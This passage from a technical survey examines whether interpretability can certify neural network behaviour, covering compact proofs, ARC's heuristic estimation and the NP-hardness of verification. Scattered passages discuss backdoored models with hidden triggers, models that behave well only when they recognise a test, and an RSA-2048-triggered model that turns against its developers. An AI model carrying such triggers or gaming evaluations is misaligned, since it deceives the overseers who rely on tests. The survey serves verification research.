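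Their $\gamma$ also gives only a single average activation for each clause, whereas in abstract interpretation $\gamma$ gives the set of all concrete values that a symbol could stand for. Replacing the first block's output with these averages changed the model's answer on up to 4.2% of formulas, even though $\alpha$ had read every clause correctly. A certificate would need a conservative $\gamma$, which gives a set containing every activation that the first block can produce for a list of clauses, and a proof that the later layers give the predicted answer on the whole set. Inverting $\alpha$ would give such sets, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that computing with them may not be feasible in practice.

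## Proofs that assume the worst about what is unexplained

Researchers usually replace the parts of a model they haven't explained with averages or random samples, which doesn't show how much harm those parts could do. Gross and colleagues instead give those parts the worst values they could take, a method they call pessimal ablation. If the model still gets the right answer, the explanation has led to a proof. Their work is the clearest example so far of a conservative explanation.

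### How the model finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP layer. Training used less than 2.5% of the $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, and the models' average accuracy over all inputs is 99.92%.

The explanation is that the head attends mostly to large numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, so after the softmax, each number gets about $e^{1.24}$, or 3.4, times as much attention as a number one smaller. On the input (12, 40, 5, 38), the 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 38 and about 92% of the total. Copying 40 then gives the answer "40" the highest score. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but all four numbers are that small on only about 0.01% of inputs.

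This explanation leaves out two small effects. Attention also depends slightly on where a number appears, and the last number affects the output through a direct path that bypasses the head. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of position on attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. That is good evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't limit how large the position effect could be on any particular input.

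### From the explanation to a bound

Write $m(x)$ for the model's margin on input $x$, which is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong one. Suppose the margin equals $\hat m(x, e)$, where $e$ stands for everything the explanation leaves open, and suppose someone has proved that the true value of $e$ lies in a set $E$. Then

$$\min_{e \in E} \hat m(x, e) > 0 \quad \text{implies} \quad m(x) > 0.$$

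The share of inputs that pass this test is a lower bound on the model's accuracy. An input that fails counts as an error, even if the model gets it right.

Testing inputs one at a time would save no work, so Gross and colleagues look for ways to check many at once. One of their proofs uses the fact that an attention head takes a weighted average. Consider the input (17, 5, 40, 23). Position effects aside, the lead of "40" over any particular wrong answer lies between its leads on (17, 17, 40, 23) and (5, 5, 40, 23). If the model is right on both, it must also be right on (17, 5, 40, 23).

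The proof therefore only needs to consider inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number. There are 87,360 ways to choose these three. For each choice, the proof assumes the position effects least favourable to the model, so it doesn't need to try every order. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is 64 here. It guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

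### What 95.3% leaves unsettled

The guarantee leaves about 787,000 inputs unsettled. The average model gets only about 13,000 inputs wrong, so it is right on nearly all of these, but the proof can't identify which ones. If a model makes even one mistake in the domain, no proof could certify that it never names the wrong number.

The proof establishes more than an average, because it counts a group of inputs only if every input in the group passes. It therefore identifies about 16 million inputs on which the model is certainly right, and none of them can contain a hidden trigger that causes a wrong answer. If something could keep all other inputs away from the model, the proof would be a certificate for that smaller domain. Gross and colleagues point out that their results for separate groups also give a bound for any other distribution of inputs. But an attacker could always choose inputs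 from groups that the proof leaves unsettled, where the guaranteed accuracy is zero.

The same method works on longer lists. For models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, trying every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $2^{70}$ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof runs in under two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4%. The result is impressive because it covers a domain of about $10^{36}$ inputs rather than a small neighbourhood of one input, though it leaves about $1.5 \times 10^{35}$ of them unsettled.

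### Shorter proofs with looser bounds

Gross and colleagues also tried 100 "sub-cubic" proofs, which use more of the explanation and avoid going through every combination of three numbers. In the model they studied most closely, copying the largest number usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 points, while copying a smaller number can favour a wrong answer by about 43. A number just below the largest gets about a third as much attention, so it could favour a wrong answer by about 13 points, enough to overturn the lead. A number three below the largest could do so by only about 1.1 points.

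The proof can therefore assume the worst about the effect of copying numbers that are far enough below the largest. If another number is too close to the largest, the proof counts the input as an error, which happens for about 6.9% of inputs in this model.

Sub-cubic proofs also bound different parts of the computation separately, which can make the bound much too loose. Suppose the margin is $f(x, y) + g(y, z)$, with these values:

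| | $y = 0$ | $y = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f$, depending on $x$ | 0 or 1 | 10 or 11 |
| $g$, depending on $z$ | 5 or 6 | −5 or −4 |

The smallest possible margin is 5, whichever value $y$ has. But the smallest $f$ is 0 and the smallest $g$ is −5, so minimising them separately gives a margin of −5, and the model appears able to fail. Those two minimums need $y$ to be 0 and 1 at once. Interval arithmetic had the same problem with the two-neuron network.

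The mean-plus-difference trick averages $f$ over $x$ and moves that average from $f$ into $g$. The averages are 0.5 for $y = 0$ and 10.5 for $y = 1$, so the new $g$ is 5.5 or 6.5 in both columns, and the rest of $f$ is −0.5 or 0.5. Minimising the two separately now gives $5.5 - 0.5 = 5$, the exact answer. The trick helps when $f$ depends strongly on $y$ and only weakly on $x$, and understanding the model helps researchers find parts of it where this is true.

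The table shows some of the proofs, with averages over the 151 models and powers of two rounded.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Inputs not proved right | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | 13,000 (all wrong) | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | 787,000 | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | 5.0 million | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic without the mean-plus-difference trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | 10.9 million | $2^{13}$ |
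| Simplified attention and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% | 6.5 million | $2^{13}$ |
| The same, simplified further | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% | 12.0 million | $2^{13}$ |
| Simplified direct path with a cruder error bound | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% | All but about 57 | $2^{13}$ |

The 57 inputs in the last row are probably lists of four equal numbers, of which there are 64. The five sub-cubic proofs in the table take about the same amount of compute for this model, so the looser ones save very little. They would have an advantage only in larger models, and even then one compute-heavy step would remain, because Gross and colleagues found no way to check the copying with little compute.

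The last column gives the unexplained dimensionality, which is the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the model fully, assuming the explanation's structure is right. With no explanation, there are 64 scores for each of $64^4$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ values. The cubic proof treats the model as three 64-by-64 tables and two 4-by-64 tables, which hold 12,800 values, or about $2^{14}$.

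Shorter proofs tend to have fewer unexplained dimensions, which supports the idea that understanding a model makes proofs about it shorter. But the number of unknown values doesn't show how much harm each could do, and one unexplained weight is enough for a rare trigger.

### Why small errors add up

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The product is almost entirely one pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", which is about 620 times stronger than the next. Multiplying the matrices takes a lot of computation, so Gross and colleagues tried to avoid it by splitting each matrix into its strongest patterns and a small residual. They could calculate most of the resulting terms with little computation, but they still needed a bound on the product of the four residuals.

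In their main model, this leftover product changes the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to its score, so the true error is about a quarter of a step. The bounds are much larger:

| Method | Largest error | Error in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the residuals and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the rest row by row | 5.67 | 0.8 |
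| Multiply them and use the largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four residuals | 43 | 6 |
| Bound all four row by row without multiplying them | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four residuals | 2,732 | 390 |

A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The inputs only go up to 63, so an error of 390 steps would allow the head to attend to any number, which makes the bound useless.

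The bounds grow because they multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector. The product can stretch a vector that much only if each matrix sends the direction it stretches most to the direction that the next one stretches most. For example, one matrix might multiply the first coordinate by 4 and erase the second, while another erases the first and multiplies the second by 4. Their product is zero, but the bound is 16. The residuals look like random noise, so they mostly don't line up, but proving this requires multiplying them out or finding a reason why it must be true.

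The noise in this model isn't completely random either. When Gross and colleagues replaced the residuals with random values of similar sizes, the largest error averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The trained model's error was about four standard deviations higher, so assuming pure noise would have underestimated it. They suspect that training allows more error on larger numbers because the largest number in a list is then more likely to exceed the rest by a wide margin. Gross and colleagues still suggest that future work could replace worst-case bounds with reasoning about the typical case, which would give an estimate instead of a proof.

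### Adding an MLP layer

Most transformers also have MLP layers, which are harder to simplify because their neurons are nonlinear. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer with 512 such neurons. The transformer adds two numbers modulo 59, so 58 + 3 gives 2.

The model represents each number as an angle, and its MLP layer has to double an angle. Earlier researchers had confirmed that it does so by trying every input. Yip and colleagues worked out how. The neurons together approximate an integral, and each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve:

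$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \rho\big(\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi)\big)\cos(kc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer, and $k$ is one of a few frequencies that the model uses. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum.

The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so at a distance $r$ from the point where a neuron samples the curve, its rectangle is off by at most $2r$. Adding up these maximum errors gives a single bound for all values of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. The bound was 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency, while the true error was 3% to 5%. The bound is much larger because it leaves out the partial cancellation between a surplus in one part of the curve and a shortage in the next, which Yip and colleagues couldn't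 compute efficiently.

The explanation also applies to other models. Yip and colleagues trained 151, and in 100 of them every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, as the explanation requires. Among those the integral described well, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive method. But these figures bound the error in one part of the MLP's calculation, not how often the model adds correctly. Trying all 3,481 possible sums is enough to prove that the models get every one right.

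### Networks that combine permutations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved bounds on the accuracy of networks with a layer of ReLU neurons. Each network receives two rearrangements of five objects and outputs the result of doing one after the other. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

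Wu and colleagues' proof applies the transfer rule to each input separately. They build an idealised network that follows their explanation exactly, calculate how far it scores the right answer ahead of the others, and bound how much the real network's scores can differ. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right too. The explanation implies that the idealised network has a symmetry that makes all inputs equivalent, so running it on one input checks it on all 14,400.

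The average guarantee over 100 networks was 50.4%, but about half the networks had a guarantee close to 100% and the other half had 0%. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with a 0% guarantee didn't fit the explanation. Some, for instance, lacked neurons that the explanation requires. Among the 55 networks that did fit, the average was 91.7%.

One network had a guarantee of 100% accuracy. Rounding errors aside, this certifies that the network gives the right answer on every input in its domain, and the proof depends on an interpretability explanation. But the domain is so tiny that trying every input took only 2.2 seconds, compared with an average of 0.75 seconds for the proof.

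### Attempts with dictionaries and larger models

People had to design each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general method that bounds the error layer by layer. The method starts from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that rebuilds the activations of many layers from one shared set of features.

Part of the error that each layer adds comes from features that affect the same neuron. Suppose one feature adds 3 to a ReLU neuron's input and another subtracts 2. The neuron outputs 1, but someone who considered only the first feature would expect 3. Ignoring the weaker features changes the neuron's output by at most the sum of the sizes of their contributions to its input. In an ordinary crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature made up only 30% of the total size of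 all contributions on average. The ignored features could therefore change the output by more than twice the strongest feature's contribution.

Adding a penalty during training raised that share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and to 80% with a 20% increase in reconstruction error. But the bounds are useful only within a single MLP layer, and are vacuous for the full model. A successful proof would also show only that the model has a low average loss on a dataset, which wouldn't rule out rare behaviour.

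Ladner and Althoff had more success by retraining a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer to keep its worst-case error small on inputs near a given sentence. This cut their proved bound on the error by about 90%, and the new autoencoder used 81% fewer features at a time, about 14 on average. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features for a sentence were guaranteed to stay among the strongest when the wording changed. GPT-2 itself may be the cause, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time. Ladner and Althoff also warn that an accurate dictionary might have no feature for something unsafe.

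Zhang and colleagues extend findings about attention in a similar way. For example, they check whether the tokens that get the most attention on one input also get the most attention on every input close to it.

### Loose bounds as a grade

Gross and colleagues use the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound to measure how well people understand a model. They answer the complaint that these bounds are too loose to be useful by arguing that a loose bound reveals a gap in the explanation. Their results give this some support. Within one type of sub-cubic proof, the bound was usually tighter for models whose attention scores were closer to a single pattern, although this explained only about 40% of the variation.

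The networks that combine permutations are a better example. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers had published two incompatible explanations of these networks, with no agreed way to choose between the explanations. When Wu and colleagues turned one of them into a proof, it guaranteed only that accuracy was at least 0% for all 100 networks. Intervening on the networks was less informative. The results had seemed consistent with that explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network to which it could not apply.

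Shorter proofs usually draw on more understanding but discard more detail, so comparing proofs of different lengths can make it look as though understanding a model makes the bounds worse. Wu and colleagues also say that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous one is only weak evidence against it, because the proof's assumptions may be more pessimistic than necessary.

The reply is a convincing defence of compact proofs as a research tool, but a good grade falls far short of a certificate. Even an excellent grade, such as a guarantee of 99.99% on the largest-of-four task, would leave about 1,700 inputs on which the model might be wrong.

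## Estimating how likely a rare behaviour is

Compact proofs give loose bounds because they must allow for small errors combining in the worst possible way, even if that almost never happens. ARC supported Gross and colleagues' work on these proofs but considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. Its researchers want to use an explanation to make a best guess at how often a model does something, then revise that guess as they learn more.

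### Independent until shown otherwise

Mathematicians already reason like this. For example, they can estimate without a proof that a tenth of π's decimal digits are zeros by treating the digits as random. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether there is a general framework for such reasoning, which treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. ARC calls the resulting argument a heuristic explanation. Unlike a valid proof, it is defeasible, meaning that later discoveries can overturn it.

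Interpretability researchers often assume that no unexamined neuron cancels the signal they are tracing. For example, if a neuron that detects curves feeds into a later neuron, they may conclude that the later one detects curves too. A proof would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal, but a heuristic explanation can leave out that possibility until someone finds such a neuron.

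ARC tried this on the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. The heuristic explanation roughly follows Gross and colleagues' cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did, but an estimate, unlike a guarantee, can be too high.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how much structure can help. Suppose a detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Someone who knows they are independent can estimate this probability with about 3 million samples, while plain sampling would need about $10^{18}$. But if the three conditions always occur together, the probability is one in a million, a trillion times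 higher than if they were independent.

### Counting surprise

ARC uses surprise accounting to judge whether an explanation has captured enough structure. This method adds the surprise of the coincidences that the explanation relies on to the surprise that remains in the behaviour once we have the explanation. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss.

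ARC demonstrates this on a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, the output on each of the 256 inputs is like a coin toss that came up "true", which is 1 bit of surprise, so the total is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Including this in the explanation takes 1 bit and leaves $256\log_2(4/3) \approx 106$ bits of surprise, for a total of about 107. One half of the circuit also computes the exact opposite of the other half. Checking this gate by gate brings the explanation to 23 bits and leaves no surprise, because "A or not A" is always true.

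The 23-bit explanation is a proof, but the best explanation does not have to be one. For a cryptographic hash function, for example, ARC would not expect to do better than treating the output as random.

Surprise accounting starts from something already observed, so it is hard to apply to a behaviour that has never appeared. ARC suggests starting from a sampled result, such as "the model did this less than once in a million runs", finding the explanation with the least total surprise, and then working out what that explanation implies about all the other inputs. For example, someone who knew only that the circuit outputs "true" on at least 99% of inputs would probably still arrive at the 23-bit explanation, which shows that the circuit never outputs "false".

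### A network with ten parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, for testing whether anyone can fully explain a model. The family that ARC studied longest takes a list of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. The smallest network in that family takes two numbers, so it only has to identify the smaller one. It has 10 parameters and gets about one input in 13,000 wrong, an error rate that ARC derived from the network's weights.

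Call the numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$. When $x_1$ is positive, and after a rescaling that doesn't change what the network computes, its two hidden neurons end up at

$$h_1 = \rho(r x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \rho(x_2 - p x_1),$$

where $\rho$ is ReLU, $r$ is at least 1 and $p$ is between 0 and 1. If $r$ and $p$ were both exactly 1, these would be the two neurons that computed $|x_1 - x_2|$ in earlier examples. The network treats $x_1$ as the larger number when $s = c_1 h_1 - c_2 h_2$ is positive, for two positive weights $c_1$ and $c_2$.

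If $x_2$ is below $p x_1$, only $h_1$ is on, so $s$ is positive and the answer is right. If $x_2$ is above $r x_1$, only $h_2$ is on, so $s$ is negative and the answer is right again. In between, both neurons are on and

$$s = (c_1 r + c_2 p)\,x_1 - (c_1 + c_2)\,x_2.$$

The network is right throughout this region only if the two coefficients are equal. In the trained network they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network's answer therefore changes along a line tilted slightly from $x_1 = x_2$, and it is wrong in the thin wedge between the two lines.

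The angle of that wedge is about half of 1/2,048 of a radian, and negative values of $x_1$ give a second wedge of the same size. The inputs come from a normal distribution in which every direction is equally likely, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle:

$$\frac{1/2048}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{12{,}900}.$$

The analysis took only a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. Because the analysis covers every direction, it also proves, rounding errors aside, that the network is right whenever the two numbers differ by more than about 0.05%, which is a certificate for that smaller domain.

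ARC puts the total surprise at around 40 bits. Of these, 14 come from checking the signs and rough sizes of the parameters, 4 from comparing coefficients in the regions away from the line $x_1 = x_2$, and 22 from the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that standard here, since training probably had to produce the two near-equalities.

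### Where the understanding stopped

The next model takes three numbers as input, has 32 parameters and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region would no longer count as an adequate explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The estimate was about as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands the model.

ARC then studied a model with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Despite substantial effort, ARC did not fully understand the model, but worked out what some of its 16 hidden neurons do. One approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others compute the maximum with one position left out. ARC used this idea to build a larger network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons, that is right 99% of the time.

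But most of the remaining 11 neurons in the trained model have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to the neurons in its own design. It also couldn't handle the approximation errors in its analysis, which grew as the neurons became more complex. So it couldn't estimate the model's accuracy well from what it knew. ARC published the problem as an open challenge, asking for a method that estimates this accuracy from the weights as efficiently as sampling does.

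A partial explanation of a network may not be enough to estimate how often it fails. The ARC researchers understood several neurons well enough to design a network more accurate than the trained one, but they couldn't tell from the weights how often the trained network fails.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that such an estimate always exists. Its matching sampling principle holds that, for any network, there is a short explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling could with the same compute. Let $M(c, x)$ be the output, where $c$ is a randomly chosen question about the network and $x$ is a random input. With roughly enough time for $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, the estimate $G(c)$ should satisfy

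$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(c) - \mathbb{E}_x M(c,x)\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x M(c,x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling. The question $c$ is random because an explanation written for one fixed question could contain the answer.

The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, it may not assume that inputs it hasn't checked behave like those it has. Suppose a network takes 20 bits, its structure gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0, and 100 random inputs all produce 1. A sampler would estimate the average output at 1. A mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001, unless someone explained why the other inputs should produce 1 too.

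In that example the sampler's estimate is probably right. The restriction makes more sense for a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because an estimate that must be based on an explanation of the good behaviour can't just extrapolate from the tests. ARC also expects a mechanistic method that can match sampling in every case to do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they contain a lot of structure.

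Unlike the circuits and features of interpretability research, these explanations may, ARC expects, be as large as the network in some cases and just as incomprehensible to people. ARC also doesn't require the algorithm to be able to verify an explanation. In the version of the principle meant for practical use, a second program builds the explanation while the network trains, and ARC asks only that the estimates be accurate on average over the randomness of training. A certificate, however, has to be checkable and hold for the particular network that someone wants to deploy.

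### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has made the most progress on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of a network with random weights over normally distributed inputs, without running the network.

Wu and colleagues' method is called cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs, calculates how each layer changes them, and so obtains the mean of the output. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes cumulants in a simple, exact way. For the nonlinear step, Wu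 and colleagues replace the activation function with a truncated series of polynomials. They also drop all cumulants above some order $K$, apart from a few corrections.

The rare-trigger model shows why dropping cumulants can be risky. Its trigger fires when $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1.999, which happens for one input in two million. A normal distribution with the same mean (1) and variance (1/6) as the sum would exceed 1.999 about 0.7% of the time, which is too high by a factor of about 14,000. Adding the third- and fourth-order cumulants only halves this estimate. An overestimate is the more cautious error, but for a distribution with heavier tails than the normal one, the estimate would be too low.

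The method suits wide networks much better, because each neuron adds many weakly related inputs, and such sums are close to normally distributed. Wu and colleagues found that the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows. They also proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the method needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and averages over the random weights.

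ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. The method sometimes reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations, though it often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised the code. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

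Sampling is weakest for rare events. If an event has a small probability $p$, estimating it from $N$ samples gives an average squared error of about $p/N$, while always guessing zero gives $p^2$. Guessing zero is therefore more accurate than sampling once $p$ falls below $1/N$. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* uses the example of a combination lock to point out that such a guess is very accurate in absolute terms but requires no work and isn't a good estimate.

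To test this case, Wu and colleagues changed the last step of four-layer networks to output whether a value exceeds 3. Their method used about as much computation as $N = 5{,}695$ samples. Its typical relative error was under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, which is 100 times below sampling's limit of $1/N$. It outperformed sampling and three other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below that limit.

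This is a strong result, but random networks have no learned behaviour to rule out. ARC says that the method tracks only the simplest departures from a normal distribution, and that in a trained network, specific higher-order departures can matter much more. ARC hopes to give the algorithm advice, updated at every training step, about which ones to track. It compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the second step, extending the result from one stage of training to the next, to be much harder.

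*Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes earlier methods for trained models that used the model's internals. They did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause the rare event and then corrects for the oversampling.

### A public contest

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on cumulant propagation. ARC said its motivation was that a very capable system might not be fooled by staged tests of whether it would undermine human control. The contest used random networks, and entrants could use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd ranked entries by squared error, with a bonus for using less computation.

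In the warm-up round, with eight hidden layers, the best entries appeared to build on ARC's own method. The first prize round used 32 layers, where the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second round, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to help methods like cumulant propagation. Entries closed on 17 October 2026.

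*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods, suggests why deeper networks were harder. The gain from ARC's third-order method reportedly fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32 layers. One entrant found that an error in the estimated mean passes from layer to layer without shrinking, so the errors accumulate. Another found that neurons close to their on/off threshold tend to switch together, which a method that treats them as independent can't represent. The survey may not reflect the best work, since the leading entrants had published nothing.

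These results show that errors can build up in estimates as well as in proofs, even in networks with no learned structure. They don't refute ARC's conjecture, which is about the best possible method rather than the best known one.

### One in a billion

A future version of these methods might estimate that a chatbot will help someone build a weapon once in a billion conversations. If the estimate is right, the chatbot has the behaviour, so the estimate can't certify that the behaviour is absent. The estimate also doesn't account for people who deliberately try to elicit the behaviour.

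If there are finitely many possible inputs, all equally likely, a proved upper bound on the behaviour's probability rules the behaviour out when the bound is below the probability of a single input. A heuristic estimate doesn't come with a proved bound, so even a very low estimate can't rule the behaviour out.

The accuracy figures for cumulant propagation don't fill this gap, because they are averages over many random networks. The method could be less accurate than average on a network with a hidden trigger.

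An estimate of how rare a behaviour is can still be useful when a certificate is impossible. That is the case for any behaviour the model has, however rare, and most large models can probably be provoked into almost anything by some input. Developers could also train a model to lower the estimate. Ordinary training may never sample a rare disaster and so can't correct it, but an estimate made from the weights might detect the risk before the disaster has ever happened. Wu and colleagues trained a small network this way to imitate a random one. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

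### Objections from a former insider

A former researcher at ARC has argued that its programme is unlikely to succeed. One worry is that the explanation will miss something important. In the example with three conditions, overlooking one correlation could make the estimate a trillion times too low.

ARC conjectures that when a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, there is always a structural reason, and that pointing it out would correct the estimate. Even if this is true, someone still has to find the reason. One of ARC's researchers acknowledges in a 2026 overview that this could be hopeless for a finished model. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it, and the same could be done to a network's weights. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it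 forms, but according to the overview, it doesn't yet have a single non-trivial example of this that it fully understands. An outside auditor who received only the final weights might not be able to use the method.

The former researcher's other main worry is the choice of inputs. A model might misbehave only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about eight prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, the figure is one in 5,000. Which figure is closer to the true rate depends on what people write, and the model's weights may contain no information about that.

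ARC has replied that an estimate only needs to be as well informed as the model, but the former researcher never found a clear meaning for that standard. The 2026 overview is more practical and accepts learning about the inputs from samples, because nothing has optimised the outside world to fool us, while training may have optimised the model to do so. That seems reasonable for accidental failures, but attackers choose inputs to cause harm.

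Developers could instead search for distributions of inputs on which the estimated risk is high, and train the model to reduce it. An example from Christiano shows the limits of this approach. A model might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge, and then act against its developers. Any input distribution that people could write down without knowing the factors would assign them a probability of almost zero. The risk estimate would be correct and the training signal negligible, but the model would still misbehave if it saw the factors. A sound verifier could never certify this model on a domain that includes them, although it might only return "unknown".

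Hilton accepts much of this. He has agreed that no realistic use of the method can avoid the problem of real-world data, and one of the objections that worries him most is that tiny probabilities get lost in the noise. But he doesn't think the case for the research depends on the current plan for estimating rare catastrophes. If ARC can develop a formal framework for heuristic arguments that works convincingly on neural networks, he expects it to be useful for something, much as a complete mechanistic account of a model would be. He also thinks the problems with real data will be easier to solve once that framework exists.

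## Arguments that no explanation could be enough

ARC turned to estimates because it considers proofs about large networks unworkable. Some theoretical results seem to support the stronger claim that no explanation could certify that a model lacks a behaviour, however good the tools become.

### Verification is NP-complete

To check whether a proposed input leads a network into the unsafe set, a computer only has to run the network, which is quick. Problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check form the class NP, and the hardest of them are NP-complete. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question. Most researchers doubt that one does, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

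Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. *Reluplex* had claimed this in 2017, but its proof had gaps. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one neuron can check a clause, because

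$$1 - \rho(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$$

is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values, so with $m$ clauses its output reaches $m$ only if every clause is satisfied. Proving that the output never reaches $m$ therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

The full proof must rule out inputs other than 0 and 1, because otherwise setting every input to ½ would satisfy every clause of any puzzle. The original proof didn't handle this step correctly, and it didn't show that a counterexample can always be written with few enough digits to check quickly.

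The problem remains NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a network's maximum output to within some fixed factor is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

An explanation with a proved error bound is one kind of certificate, so these results apply to it too. If P and NP differ, no fast method can find a certificate for every network that lacks a given behaviour. Most researchers expect that some 3-SAT puzzles with no solution have no short proof that none exists. If so, some networks that lack a behaviour have no certificate short enough for anyone to check.

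The best reply is that these results concern the worst case. NP-completeness means that some networks are probably very hard to verify, but it doesn't show that the networks people train are among them. *Reluplex* itself introduced a solver that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could. By 2026, α,β-CROWN was settling 94% of the instances in the main track of the verification contest.

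Sälzer and Lange also show that the difficulty comes from not knowing which neurons are on or off. The problem is therefore easy for networks with only a few ReLU neurons. It should also be manageable for a large network if most of its neurons provably never switch within the domain. If only 20 neurons can switch, we can answer the question by solving about a million linear programs, one for each on/off pattern. An explanation could help by showing which neurons matter.

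The reply is weaker when we don't trust whoever built the network. As *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes, cryptographic theory shows that some deliberately planted behaviours cannot feasibly be found.

### A hardness assumption that turned out to be false

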